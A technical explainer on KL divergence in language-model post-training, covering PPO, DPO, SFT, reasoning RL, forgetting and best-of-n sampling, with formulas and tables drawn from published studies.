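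In OpenAI's three comparable runs, the total penalty (β times the divergence) rose from 0.38 at β = 0.10 to 0.66 at β = 0.07 and 0.95 at β = 0.05, because the divergence grew by a larger factor than β shrank. The inverse-square rule predicts a rise of this kind, since if the divergence grows with 1/β², the total penalty grows with 1/β.

Anthropic's runs used a coefficient 50 times lower than OpenAI's final runs did, and the total penalty was also lower. If the penalty had been what limited the divergence, the rule would predict tens of thousands of nats. The approximation breaks down long before that, but a divergence below 100 nats still shows that something else was limiting it. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

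### What limits the divergence when the penalty is weak

The size and number of a policy's updates limit how far it can move, whatever the value of β. Bai and colleagues set the learning rate at a hundredth of the rate used in pretraining, and in one series of runs they also halved it after every 100,000 samples. They stopped some runs early because training had become unstable.

PPO also limits each round of updates by comparing each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction that training favors, PPO gives no incentive to move it further. Bai and colleagues set the limit at 20 percent. Changes can still accumulate over many rounds. A token whose probability rises by 20 percent in each of ten rounds ends up about six times as likely.

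Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty, which measures drift from a starting model, with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less predictable. The bonus increases whenever a response becomes less likely under the policy, however far the policy has drifted, so it doesn't pull the policy back toward the starting model as the KL penalty does.

In these experiments, the learning rate mattered much more than the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty worked well, while policies trained with the bonus quickly learned to exploit the reward model. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the bonus can't explain its stability. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

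Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between each policy and the one before it. This divergence stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, despite the lower learning rates. Reducing PPO's limit on probability changes to one part in 10,000 did not prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing. Each setting had only one run, so the odd difference between model sizes may be due to chance, but the divergence between successive policies grew at all three sizes.

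The shape of the curve also affects how to read a final figure. In the well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence rose quickly at first and then slowly. This fits the square law, since the penalty is almost zero near the starting model and steepens as the policy moves away. With the entropy bonus, the divergence of the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models rose in a nearly straight line. Stopping such a run halfway would roughly halve the reported figure, while stopping a well-penalized run halfway may change it much less.

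Published runs vary in length. Ziegler and colleagues' runs used 2 million responses, and those for OpenAI's summarization models used 1 million. Each standard run by Brown and colleagues used 75,000 and took about five hours on four A100 graphics processors. A short run may show a low divergence only because training ended before the policy could move further from its starting point.

How far researchers can safely let a policy move also depends on the reward model's training data. OpenAI collected new comparisons from its intermediate policies. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, before the final 1.3-billion-parameter run, the reward model had been trained on about 4,000 pairs in which the 19.0-nat policy wrote both summaries. The final policy, at 18.0 nats, was no further from the SFT model. Two policies equally far from a starting model can still write differently,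 but the reward model had at least been trained on some text from that distance. Reaching 18 nats would have been riskier with a reward model trained only on the SFT model's summaries.

### Why β does not give the divergence of a DPO run

DPO also has a β, but it trains on stored pairs of responses and doesn't sample from the policy. It treats a response's reward as β times its log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Çağatan and Akgün set out the resulting formula, in which the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

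Suppose β is 0.1 and people prefer one response to the other 90 percent of the time. The log-odds are 2.2, so the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 22 nats for the policy to fit the preference. At a β of 0.01, they must differ by 220 nats.

These are differences between two particular responses, and the policy may hardly ever write either of them. If the rejected response had a probability of one in a million under the reference model, training could produce the whole 22-nat difference by making that response even rarer, and the KL divergence would rise by only about a millionth of a nat. Training on such pairs can also move the policy far from the reference model on responses that the data never included, and the loss doesn't measure that movement. The only way to find the divergence is to measure it on samples from the finished policy, as Amini and colleagues did.

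A related method, SimPO, drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy and requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The SFT model from which training started is the natural baseline for measuring SimPO's divergence, because it makes the figure comparable with those for PPO and DPO.

### Gaps in the table and the likely direction of bias

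Nine of the table's 11 numerical entries are for texts of fewer than 50 tokens, and six come from one project on one collection of Reddit posts. The three OpenAI and Anthropic papers aren't fully independent either, since Dario Amodei is an author of all three and several other researchers worked on two. These researchers could have carried habits in setting β or choosing a target from one project to the next.

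For dialogue, the table gives only an upper bound. Its one DPO entry is for a GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews. The table has no rows for InstructGPT, Meta's Llama 2 or any frontier chat model of 2025 or 2026, so it can't show a normal range for current chat models. Their developers may have published figures that the table doesn't include.

OpenAI's six figures have no error ranges. A difference of 1 nat, such as between 18.0 and 19.0, could easily come from a different random seed.

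The published figures probably understate how far preference training in general moves a model, because reporting is selective. Researchers usually describe the policies they kept and discard runs that moved so far that the text deteriorated. OpenAI did publish samples from a policy at 250 nats, but as an example of excessive optimization. Teams that penalize the divergence are also more likely to track and report it, and the penalty keeps their figures down.

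Some small divergences also go unreported, because researchers have no reason to feature a run that barely changed the model. The table includes the 1.8-nat policy because OpenAI documented every policy it had used to collect comparisons, not only its final models.

The short responses add another downward bias. At about 0.3 nats per token, the rate for the 14-nat summaries, a full 128-token reply would diverge by about 38 nats. That is within Anthropic's ceiling, but a rate more than twice as high would be too.

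## Divergence used by supervised fine-tuning and by reasoning training

The published figures for preference training, mostly between 2 and 19 nats per response, do not cover SFT or the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that many recipes now include. SFT has moved at least one model about as far per token as the early preference runs did, while reinforcement learning on mathematics moved it much less. But reasoning models write far longer responses, so their total divergence per response can reach hundreds of nats.

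### From the pretrained model to the SFT model

Nothing in the SFT objective keeps a model near its starting point. Lambert shows that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the example answers and the model, with the examples as the first argument, and the pretrained model doesn't appear in that formula. How far SFT moves a model therefore depends on how much the examples differ from the model's own writing, how long training runs, and the learning rate.

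In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they used a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. They compared each trained model with the pretrained model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

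| Model | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | MATH-500 score | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 0 | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| After SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 | 77.2 | 41.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 87.8 | 70.0 |

Values this small are almost certainly means over tokens. If so, a 500-token solution diverges by about 186 nats after SFT and 42 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, SFT moved the model more than four times as far as reinforcement learning did and improved accuracy less. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training problems, SFT moved the model about 15 times as far and lowered the score by 28 points.

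These results come from one pretrained model and one set of problems, and the SFT row covers only solutions that the larger model wrote without its long "thinking" mode. Training on examples closer to the pretrained model's own style would probably have moved it less.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found a larger number in a much broader survey, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models their developers had started from. Rather than sample responses, they recorded the log-probability that each model gives to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. They then approximated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance of the difference in their log-probabilities.

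The median was 0.40 bits per byte. The passages averaged 972 bytes, so that is about 270 nats per passage, or 1.1 nats per token if a token averages four bytes.

The 270 nats are a poor measure of how much SFT changes a model. Neither model in a pair wrote the passages, and chat training does little to keep a model's predictions accurate on scraped web pages and code. Kishino and colleagues also compared models before and after 8-bit quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The median difference was 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than for fine-tuning, although people use 8-bit models because their answers hardly change. On the same scale, two small models that differed only in their random seeds were about 0.1 apart, and randomly chosen models of the same type were 0.95 apart.

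Other measurements are too narrow to convert. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares LLaMA-3-8B with its fine-tuned versions only on the first token of the answer. It keeps the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on those ten tokens, and the pretrained model gives them a total of 20 percent, in the same proportions. The full divergence at that token would be about 1.61 nats, but rescaling would reduce it to zero.

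### Counting changed tokens

Some researchers count the tokens that changed instead of adding up log-ratios. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) has a chat model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token, and then checks how the pretrained model ranks each choice. A token counts as shifted if the pretrained model ranks it below third.

By this count, the pretrained model would have written most of a chat model's answer. *Nudging* (2024) builds on that finding by inserting the chat model's tokens where the pretrained model is uncertain about the next token, since the two models disagree more often there. The pretrained model writes the rest.

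*The Imitation Game* (2026) counts shifted tokens in the same way after training on reasoning problems and finds far more after SFT than after GRPO. Many of the SFT shifts were in phrasing and presentation, which the model had picked up from its training examples. *SRFT* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where reinforcement learning left most token probabilities almost unchanged.

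KL divergence can be high even when few tokens shift in rank. A token whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99 may have ranked first both before and after training, yet it adds 0.91 nats. Forty such tokens would add 36 nats, even if none of them changed rank.

### How prompt format changes the figure

Chat training wraps each conversation in a template whose marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. A pretrained model may never have seen those tokens, so if researchers give both models the templated prompt, part of the measured divergence comes from the format being new to the pretrained model.

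The marker that ends a reply can add a lot to the measured divergence. If the chat model ends its reply with a probability of 0.9 and the pretrained model gives that marker a probability of one in a million, this one token adds 13.7 nats, almost as much as the total divergence of OpenAI's summarizer, which is 14 nats. Leaving the marker out of the sum removes those nats. Letting the pretrained model end the text in its own way also removes them, provided it would have stopped there too.

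Much of the chat behavior also depends on the template. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) combined a pretrained model with its chat version, using the chat model's internal activations at the template markers and the pretrained model's activations everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over the full response and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start. Restoring half of the features most specific to the chat model worked no better than restoring only the activations at the markers.

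A plain question-and-answer prompt with a few examples would usually bring the pretrained model closer to the chat model, because a good prompt produces some of the same changes in behavior as SFT. The divergence would then measure how much SFT adds to what prompting can already achieve. Reports of distance from a pretrained model should give the exact prompt that each model received and say how the calculation treats the end of the response.

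### Why figures from successive stages don't add up

The sum of the KL divergences for each training stage can be far from the total divergence. The table illustrates this for a prompt with two possible answers, one direct and one evasive, under two possible outcomes of preference training.

| Model | Direct answer | Evasive answer | KL from the previous stage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10% | 90% | — |
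| SFT | 50% | 50% | 0.51 |
| Final model, outcome A | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Final model, outcome B | 10% | 90% | 0.37 |

The per-stage divergences add up to 0.88 nats in both outcomes, but the final model's divergence from the pretrained model is 1.76 nats in outcome A and zero in outcome B, where preference training exactly undid SFT.

For any single response, the log-ratios of the two stages add up to the total log-ratio, but their averages don't add up to the total average. The SFT average weights each response by how often the SFT model gives it, while the total weights it by how often the final model gives it. In outcome A, the final model mostly gives the answer that SFT had made five times as likely, so SFT accounts for 1.39 nats of the total instead of 0.51.

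Researchers can split a total correctly by sampling responses from the final model, scoring them under all three models and averaging each stage's log-ratio over those same responses. The two averages add up exactly to the total, though the SFT part can be negative, as in outcome B.

### Reasoning training: little per token, much per response

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often runs with the penalty coefficient β at zero. A program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert gives the example of GLM-5, whose developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement. For TMax, a recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero.

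His OLMo 2 7B run started from the pretrained model, without SFT. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he calls "a healthy shape". Because the reference was the pretrained model, the divergence probably includes format changes that SFT would have made in another recipe. A run that starts from an SFT model could learn just as much mathematics and show a smaller divergence.

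The best figure for the level of divergence is the 0.084 nats per token that Huan and colleagues measured on MATH-500. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution diverges by 84 nats, a 5,000-token solution by 420 and a 10,000-token solution by 840. These totals are extrapolations, and those for the longer solutions may be too high because the rate may not stay constant along a response.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using solutions that the trained versions wrote to competition problems. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a solution, where the approach is set. It fell through the middle and rose a little at the end.

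In the model trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty, more than 83 percent of token positions showed almost no divergence. In the model trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, the share was over 98 percent. SFT on the same pretrained model changed many more positions, throughout the response.

The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats per token, so their values can't be converted to KL. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to nearly 1 adds 6.9 nats of KL but at most 0.69 nats of Jensen–Shannon divergence. Even so, sparse changes can produce a large total. If 2 percent of the tokens in a 10,000-token solution each add half a nat, the total is 100 nats, and if 17 percent do, it is 850.

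The Qwen Pilot Team also tested whether those few positions matter. When they replaced a small fraction of the pretrained model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the pretrained model's choices into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down. The gain from training therefore depends on a small number of tokens, regardless of how much divergence the rest of the solution adds.

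In principle, a gain in accuracy needs very little divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if a model answers correctly with probability p, the smallest KL divergence at which it can always be correct is −log p. For p = 0.44, that is 0.82 nats for the whole response. To reach a success rate q short of certainty, the minimum is

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with a β of only 0.0001, and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 44 to about 70 percent. The formula gives a minimum of 0.14 nats for that improvement. To come close to that minimum, the policy would have to keep the relative frequencies of all its correct solutions, down to the wording. Real training has no way to do this, and without a penalty, little in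 the training objective encourages it.

Readers of training logs also need to know which divergence a curve shows. Lambert reports that in long tasks with many tool calls, the drift that breaks training is between the copy of the model that generates the responses and the copy that training is updating. Newer recipes monitor and limit that gap, which can stay near zero while the model moves far from its starting point.

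### KL divergence and the loss of earlier abilities

A large divergence matters in practice if the model loses skills during training. For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings, and used no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they ran six benchmarks on unrelated skills, including general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

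As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their old scores barely changed. The SFT models also improved, but their old scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, for which another model, DeepSeek R1, had written the example solutions.

The loss followed the KL divergence on the new task in the reference-first order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), though less closely than in the small image network. This divergence becomes large when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model gave.

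In the image network's odd-or-even task, any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so two equally accurate models can diverge from the starting network by very different amounts. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five even labels a probability of 18 percent and each odd label 2 percent. Removing the odd labels and scaling up the even ones in proportion gives perfect accuracy at a policy-first divergence of 0.11 nats. SFT on examples that label every even digit "0" also gives perfect accuracy, but at 1.71 nats.

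Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four training methods. The two that used the model's own samples caused less divergence and less forgetting than the two that used fixed examples. Whether a method also used wrong answers made no difference.

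SFT can also cause little forgetting. When the image network was trained by SFT on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A network trained by SFT on the outputs of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning matched that teacher. Forgetting depends on the distribution that the examples lead the model to, so choosing suitable examples can reduce it.

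Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, this kind of training finds the correct policy with the smallest policy-first divergence. In the image network, however, forgetting followed the reference-first divergence slightly more closely, and a language model can have a small divergence in one order and a large one in the other. The test with specially chosen labels, which is the best evidence that divergence causes forgetting, also comes only from the image network.

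### Where later fine-tuning becomes harmful

Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for the point at which further training ruins a finished model. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model with GRPO to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with settings from gentle to aggressive. They measured divergence from the model just before this fine-tuning, so the figures exclude changes from the earlier SFT and safety training.

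Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all five models, although the larger ones declined less before that point. In a further test on Mistral models, with 48 combinations of settings and either GSM8K or general instructions as training data, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. The safety training itself had produced a divergence of about 0.1 nats per token.

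The KL divergence here is computed policy-first with the k3 estimator, averaged over tokens within each response and then across responses. Totals for whole responses are therefore approximate, at about 30 nats for a 100-token answer and 90 nats for a 300-token one. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, not people.

OpenAI's final summarizers, which OpenAI chose to keep, diverged by about 0.29 and 0.38 nats per token, so 0.3 nats per token is not a general limit. In those runs, every update was meant to improve the summaries, and the penalty discouraged changes that raised the reward by less than they raised the penalty. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, by contrast, moves a model toward short mathematical solutions, and nothing in the loss limits changes to its other answers.

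Sabbaghi and colleagues' own results also show that the damage depends on more than the size of the divergence. When they raised the learning rate tenfold in one experiment, the divergence rose only slightly, but helpfulness fell sharply.

How much a model loses in later fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. FRPO modifies GRPO to put more weight on a model's worst responses, so that the reward stays high across nearby policies. Models trained on mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO both reached 73.0 percent on MATH-500. After identical fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3 percent and the best FRPO model to 64.5 percent, while their coding scores were almost the same.

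### Whether "a few dozen nats" describes post-training

The phrase fits preference training on short responses but not post-training as a whole, mostly because of response length. The table shows the response length at which divergence reaches 36 nats, or three dozen, for each per-token rate.

| Training and prompts | Nats per token | Tokens needed to reach 36 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, Reddit summaries (OpenAI's final models) | 0.29–0.38 | 95–124 |
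| SFT on mathematics, mathematics prompts (Huan and colleagues) | 0.372 | 97 |
| SFT on mathematics, instruction prompts (Huan and colleagues) | 0.283 | 127 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, mathematics prompts (Huan and colleagues) | 0.084 | 429 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction prompts (Huan and colleagues) | 0.019 | 1,895 |
| Later fine-tuning, where helpfulness collapses (Sabbaghi and colleagues) | 0.3 | 120 |

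OpenAI's summaries stayed below 36 nats only because they had fewer than 48 tokens. A reasoning model passes 36 nats within a page of reasoning, even though its average divergence per token is far lower. The rates come from different models, prompts and estimators, so a difference of 20 or 30 percent between rows means little. The fourfold gap between SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, comes from a single controlled comparison.

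For a complete training pipeline, the reported figure should be the released model's divergence from the pretrained model, measured on the released model's own responses. It should be given per token and per response, with the prompt format stated. With SFT included, the divergence could easily exceed 100 nats even for a response of ordinary length.

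## Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

A figure such as 10 nats is hard to picture. Best-of-n sampling helps because it produces a known divergence without any training. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, and only the frequencies of the reference model's own responses change. As long as the model rarely repeats itself, the KL divergence depends on n alone:

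KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In one example from Gao and colleagues, a model with 1.2 billion parameters answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a very small reward model picked the best answer. A single sample was a ramble about mussels and clams. The best of 10 samples, at a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, was "A sponge". The best of 100, at 3.6 nats, was about a tornado, and the best of 30,000, at 9.3 nats, was about a pothole. The reward model's score rose each time, though a person would prefer "A sponge" to the later answers.

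### Deriving the formula

The derivation ranks each response by u, the share of the reference model's responses that score below it, so a response with u = 0.9 beats 90 percent of them. Assuming that no two samples have the same text or the same score, a single sample from the reference model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1.

1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n samples do, which has probability u^n.
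2. The density of the best sample's rank is the derivative of that probability, n·u^(n−1). For a single sample, the density is 1 everywhere.
3. Selection depends only on rank, so a response of rank u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u.
4. The average of log u over the best sample's rank is ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = −1/n.
5. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, which is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n.

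With n = 2, the top-ranked response becomes twice as likely, a response in the middle of the ranking keeps its original probability, and the divergence is 0.19 nats. No response can become more than n times as likely, so no log-ratio can exceed log n. For large n, the divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the selected responses, is about 1 nat below that limit, and most selected responses have log-ratios within about 1 nat of the average.

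| n | KL (nats) | Win rate against one reference response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 88.9% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The win rate is the probability that the selected response scores higher than a fresh sample from the reference model. Including the fresh sample, there are n + 1 samples, each equally likely to score highest, so the selected response wins with probability n/(n + 1). Selection and comparison use the same reward model, so a win rate of 99.9 percent does not measure whether people would prefer the selected response.

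### Why the formula is an upper bound

Several papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound, because a real language model can write the same response twice. A response with a probability of 0.3 takes up 30 percent of the rank scale. The derivation gives more weight to the top of that stretch than to the bottom, and the formula counts this difference as divergence even though both are the same text.

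The error can be large when the reference model has few likely responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are that answer, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 8, the true divergence is 0.67 nats and the formula gives 1.20. At n = 1,000, the values are 0.69 and 5.9. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the better answer's probability can rise only from one half to one.

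Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two samples from the reference model are identical. This error is negligible for most texts of a sentence or more. For example, a 40-token summary in which every token has a probability of one half has an overall probability of about one in a trillion. If no summary is more likely than that, the error is below 0.01 nats even at n = 60,000.

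Short factual answers repeat much more often. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n = 20. They scored each response by its probability under the reference model, which favors the responses most likely to repeat, but rewarding short responses instead gave similar results. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also makes repeats more common.

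To correct the error, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs one extra number, the reference model's probability ε for the selected response:

KL ≈ (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log( [1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε )

The estimator treats the selected response as the highest-scoring one possible, so that it takes up the top ε of the rank scale. The first term applies the original derivation to the ranks below that response, and the second is the response's exact contribution to the divergence. In the two-answer example with n = 8, the estimator gives 0.672 nats, against a true value of 0.668. When ε is far smaller than 1/n, the estimator gives almost the same result as the simple formula.

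For a set of prompts, the estimate is an average over many selected responses. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

Single estimates can vary widely if a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some sets of n samples. In one of their examples, the best of five possible responses has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the true divergence first levels off at about 1.4 nats, where the second-best response wins nearly every time. It climbs toward its limit of 9.2 nats only when n approaches 10,000.

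### Win rate for a given divergence

Ties also lower the win rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on it. In the two-answer example, the win rate can't exceed 75 percent, because the reference model gives the better answer half the time and best-of-n can then at best tie, which counts as half a win. Published curves of win rate against KL that use the simple formula are conservative, because the true divergence at each point is the same or lower.

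Best-of-n also comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence. At 1.20 nats, no policy can exceed a win rate of 89.0 percent when there are no ties, and best-of-8 reaches 88.9 percent. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with the best possible policies for a model with three possible responses and found nearly the same trade-off between win rate and KL, although the policies could differ considerably.

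They also analyzed a simpler method, which samples until a response reaches a fixed score. If a share w of the reference model's responses reaches that score, each of those becomes 1/w times as likely, and the divergence is exactly log(1/w). At 1.20 nats, 30 percent of responses pass and the win rate is 85 percent, a little below best-of-8's, but the method needs only 3.3 samples on average instead of 8. At 10 nats, it keeps only the top 1 in 22,000 responses.

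Selection alone can also approximate the policy that training is meant to produce, which is the exact solution of the penalized objective. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a method that picks one of n samples at random, favoring those with higher scores. The KL divergence from the exact solution to this method's output shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so with enough samples the method can come as close to that solution as desired.

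### Converting training figures

A reader can convert a trained model's KL to a best-of-n equivalent by finding the n that gives the same KL. Above about 3 nats, n is close to e^(KL + 1), so each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7.

| Training run | KL per response (nats) | n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, β = 0.35 | 1.8 | 15 |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries, β = 0.10 | 3.8 | 120 |
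| OpenAI, descriptive continuations | 6 | 1,100 |
| OpenAI, cheerful continuations | 10 | 60,000 |
| OpenAI, final 6.7B summarizer | 14 | 3.3 million |
| OpenAI, final 1.3B summarizer | 18 | 180 million |
| Anthropic, dialogue, upper limit | 100 | 7 × 10^43 |

To reach 14 nats by best-of-n sampling, OpenAI's SFT model would have to generate 3.3 million summaries of each post and keep one. With each summary under 48 tokens, that is up to about 160 million tokens per post. These values of n are rough, because if a second training run with a different random seed ended 1 nat higher, the equivalent n would nearly triple.

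Response length also affects the comparison. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.2 nats at any response length, as long as there are no ties, while the divergence from training accumulates token by token. The total estimated earlier for a 5,000-token mathematics solution was 420 nats, and best-of-n would need an n with 183 digits to match it.

Selecting a response piece by piece makes the divergence grow with length as well. If the reward model can score unfinished text, the reference model can write eight versions of the first 50 tokens, keep the best, write eight continuations of that, and so on. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most the value from the simple formula multiplied by the average number of pieces. For a 500-token answer, this bound is 12 nats, compared with 1.2 for ordinary best-of-8, although both methods generate 4,000 tokens.

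### Why equal KL does not mean equal effect

A policy trained to a KL divergence of 10 nats doesn't necessarily write as well as the best of 60,000 samples from its starting model. Gao and colleagues optimized against the same reward models with both best-of-n and PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. PPO moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same gain in reward.

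According to Gao and colleagues, best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a PPO run reaches 5 nats after 100 steps, this pattern predicts 20 nats after 200, while doubling n in best-of-n adds at most about 0.69 nats.

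Best-of-n is also efficient because it changes the probabilities of responses with nearly the same score by nearly the same factor, so nearly all its divergence comes from favoring higher scores. Training also causes divergence that doesn't affect the reward. When a response scores well, training makes the whole text more likely, including phrases that had nothing to do with the score.

Suppose a policy favors high scores exactly as best-of-64 does, which gives it a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the reference model. It has also learned to start every response with a phrase that starts only 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses and has no effect on the score. The phrase adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for a total of 10.1. The policy then has the same KL as best-of-65,000 but earns only the rewards of best-of-64.

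Selection can also increase divergence without improving the responses, if the score is meaningless. Suppose the score is a hash of the text. Picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 samples still produces a divergence of 10 nats, but the selected responses read like ordinary samples.

The converted n is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how strongly a policy favors high-scoring responses. A more informative conversion starts from the policy's measured win rate. If the reward model prefers the policy's response to the reference model's 95 percent of the time, the matching n is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and best-of-19 sampling has a divergence of 2.0 nats. If the policy's actual divergence is 10 nats, only about 2 of them were needed to reach that win rate. The other 8 may still have raised the average reward, because the win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

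Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal reward-model scores instead of equal KL. PPO still needed a higher reward-model score at first to get the same score from the larger model, but its score from the larger model eventually peaked higher.

### Training a policy to match best-of-n

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation per answer as sampling once. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that the policy needs only one sample per answer.

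They show that the best-of-n distribution is the exact solution of a KL-penalized objective in which β is 1/(n − 1), or 0.14 for n = 8 and 0.016 for n = 64. Apart from a correction for repeated responses, the reward is the logarithm of the fraction of other responses that a response beats. A response in the middle gets −0.69, and one that beats only 1 percent of the others gets −4.6. The best response gets zero, so the policy gains more by avoiding bad responses than by producing exceptional ones.

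Training a policy directly to match best-of-n for a large n would require many samples and very accurate ranks. Sessa and colleagues instead train in steps, using the fact that the best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to the best of four samples from the original model. After 16 doublings, a policy would match best-of-65,536, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model, without comparing more than two samples at a time.

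J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, replaces separate rounds with an anchor, a slowly moving copy of the policy. For each prompt, two responses are sampled from the anchor and one from the policy. Training makes the higher-scoring anchor response more likely and penalizes the policy's response if it scores below both. It also pulls the policy toward the anchor.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, on Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE with four values of β between 0.001 and 1 and plotted reward against KL for every run. J-BOND had the better trade-off in every comparison. Its KL rose almost linearly, which is consistent with repeatedly doubling n, since each doubling adds 0.69 nats when n is large.

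They also tested the best checkpoints from each method. Gemini, another Google model, rated the checkpoints' answers against those of three other models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The remaining scores are percentages on standard benchmarks.

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Rating against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Rating against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Rating against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
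| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

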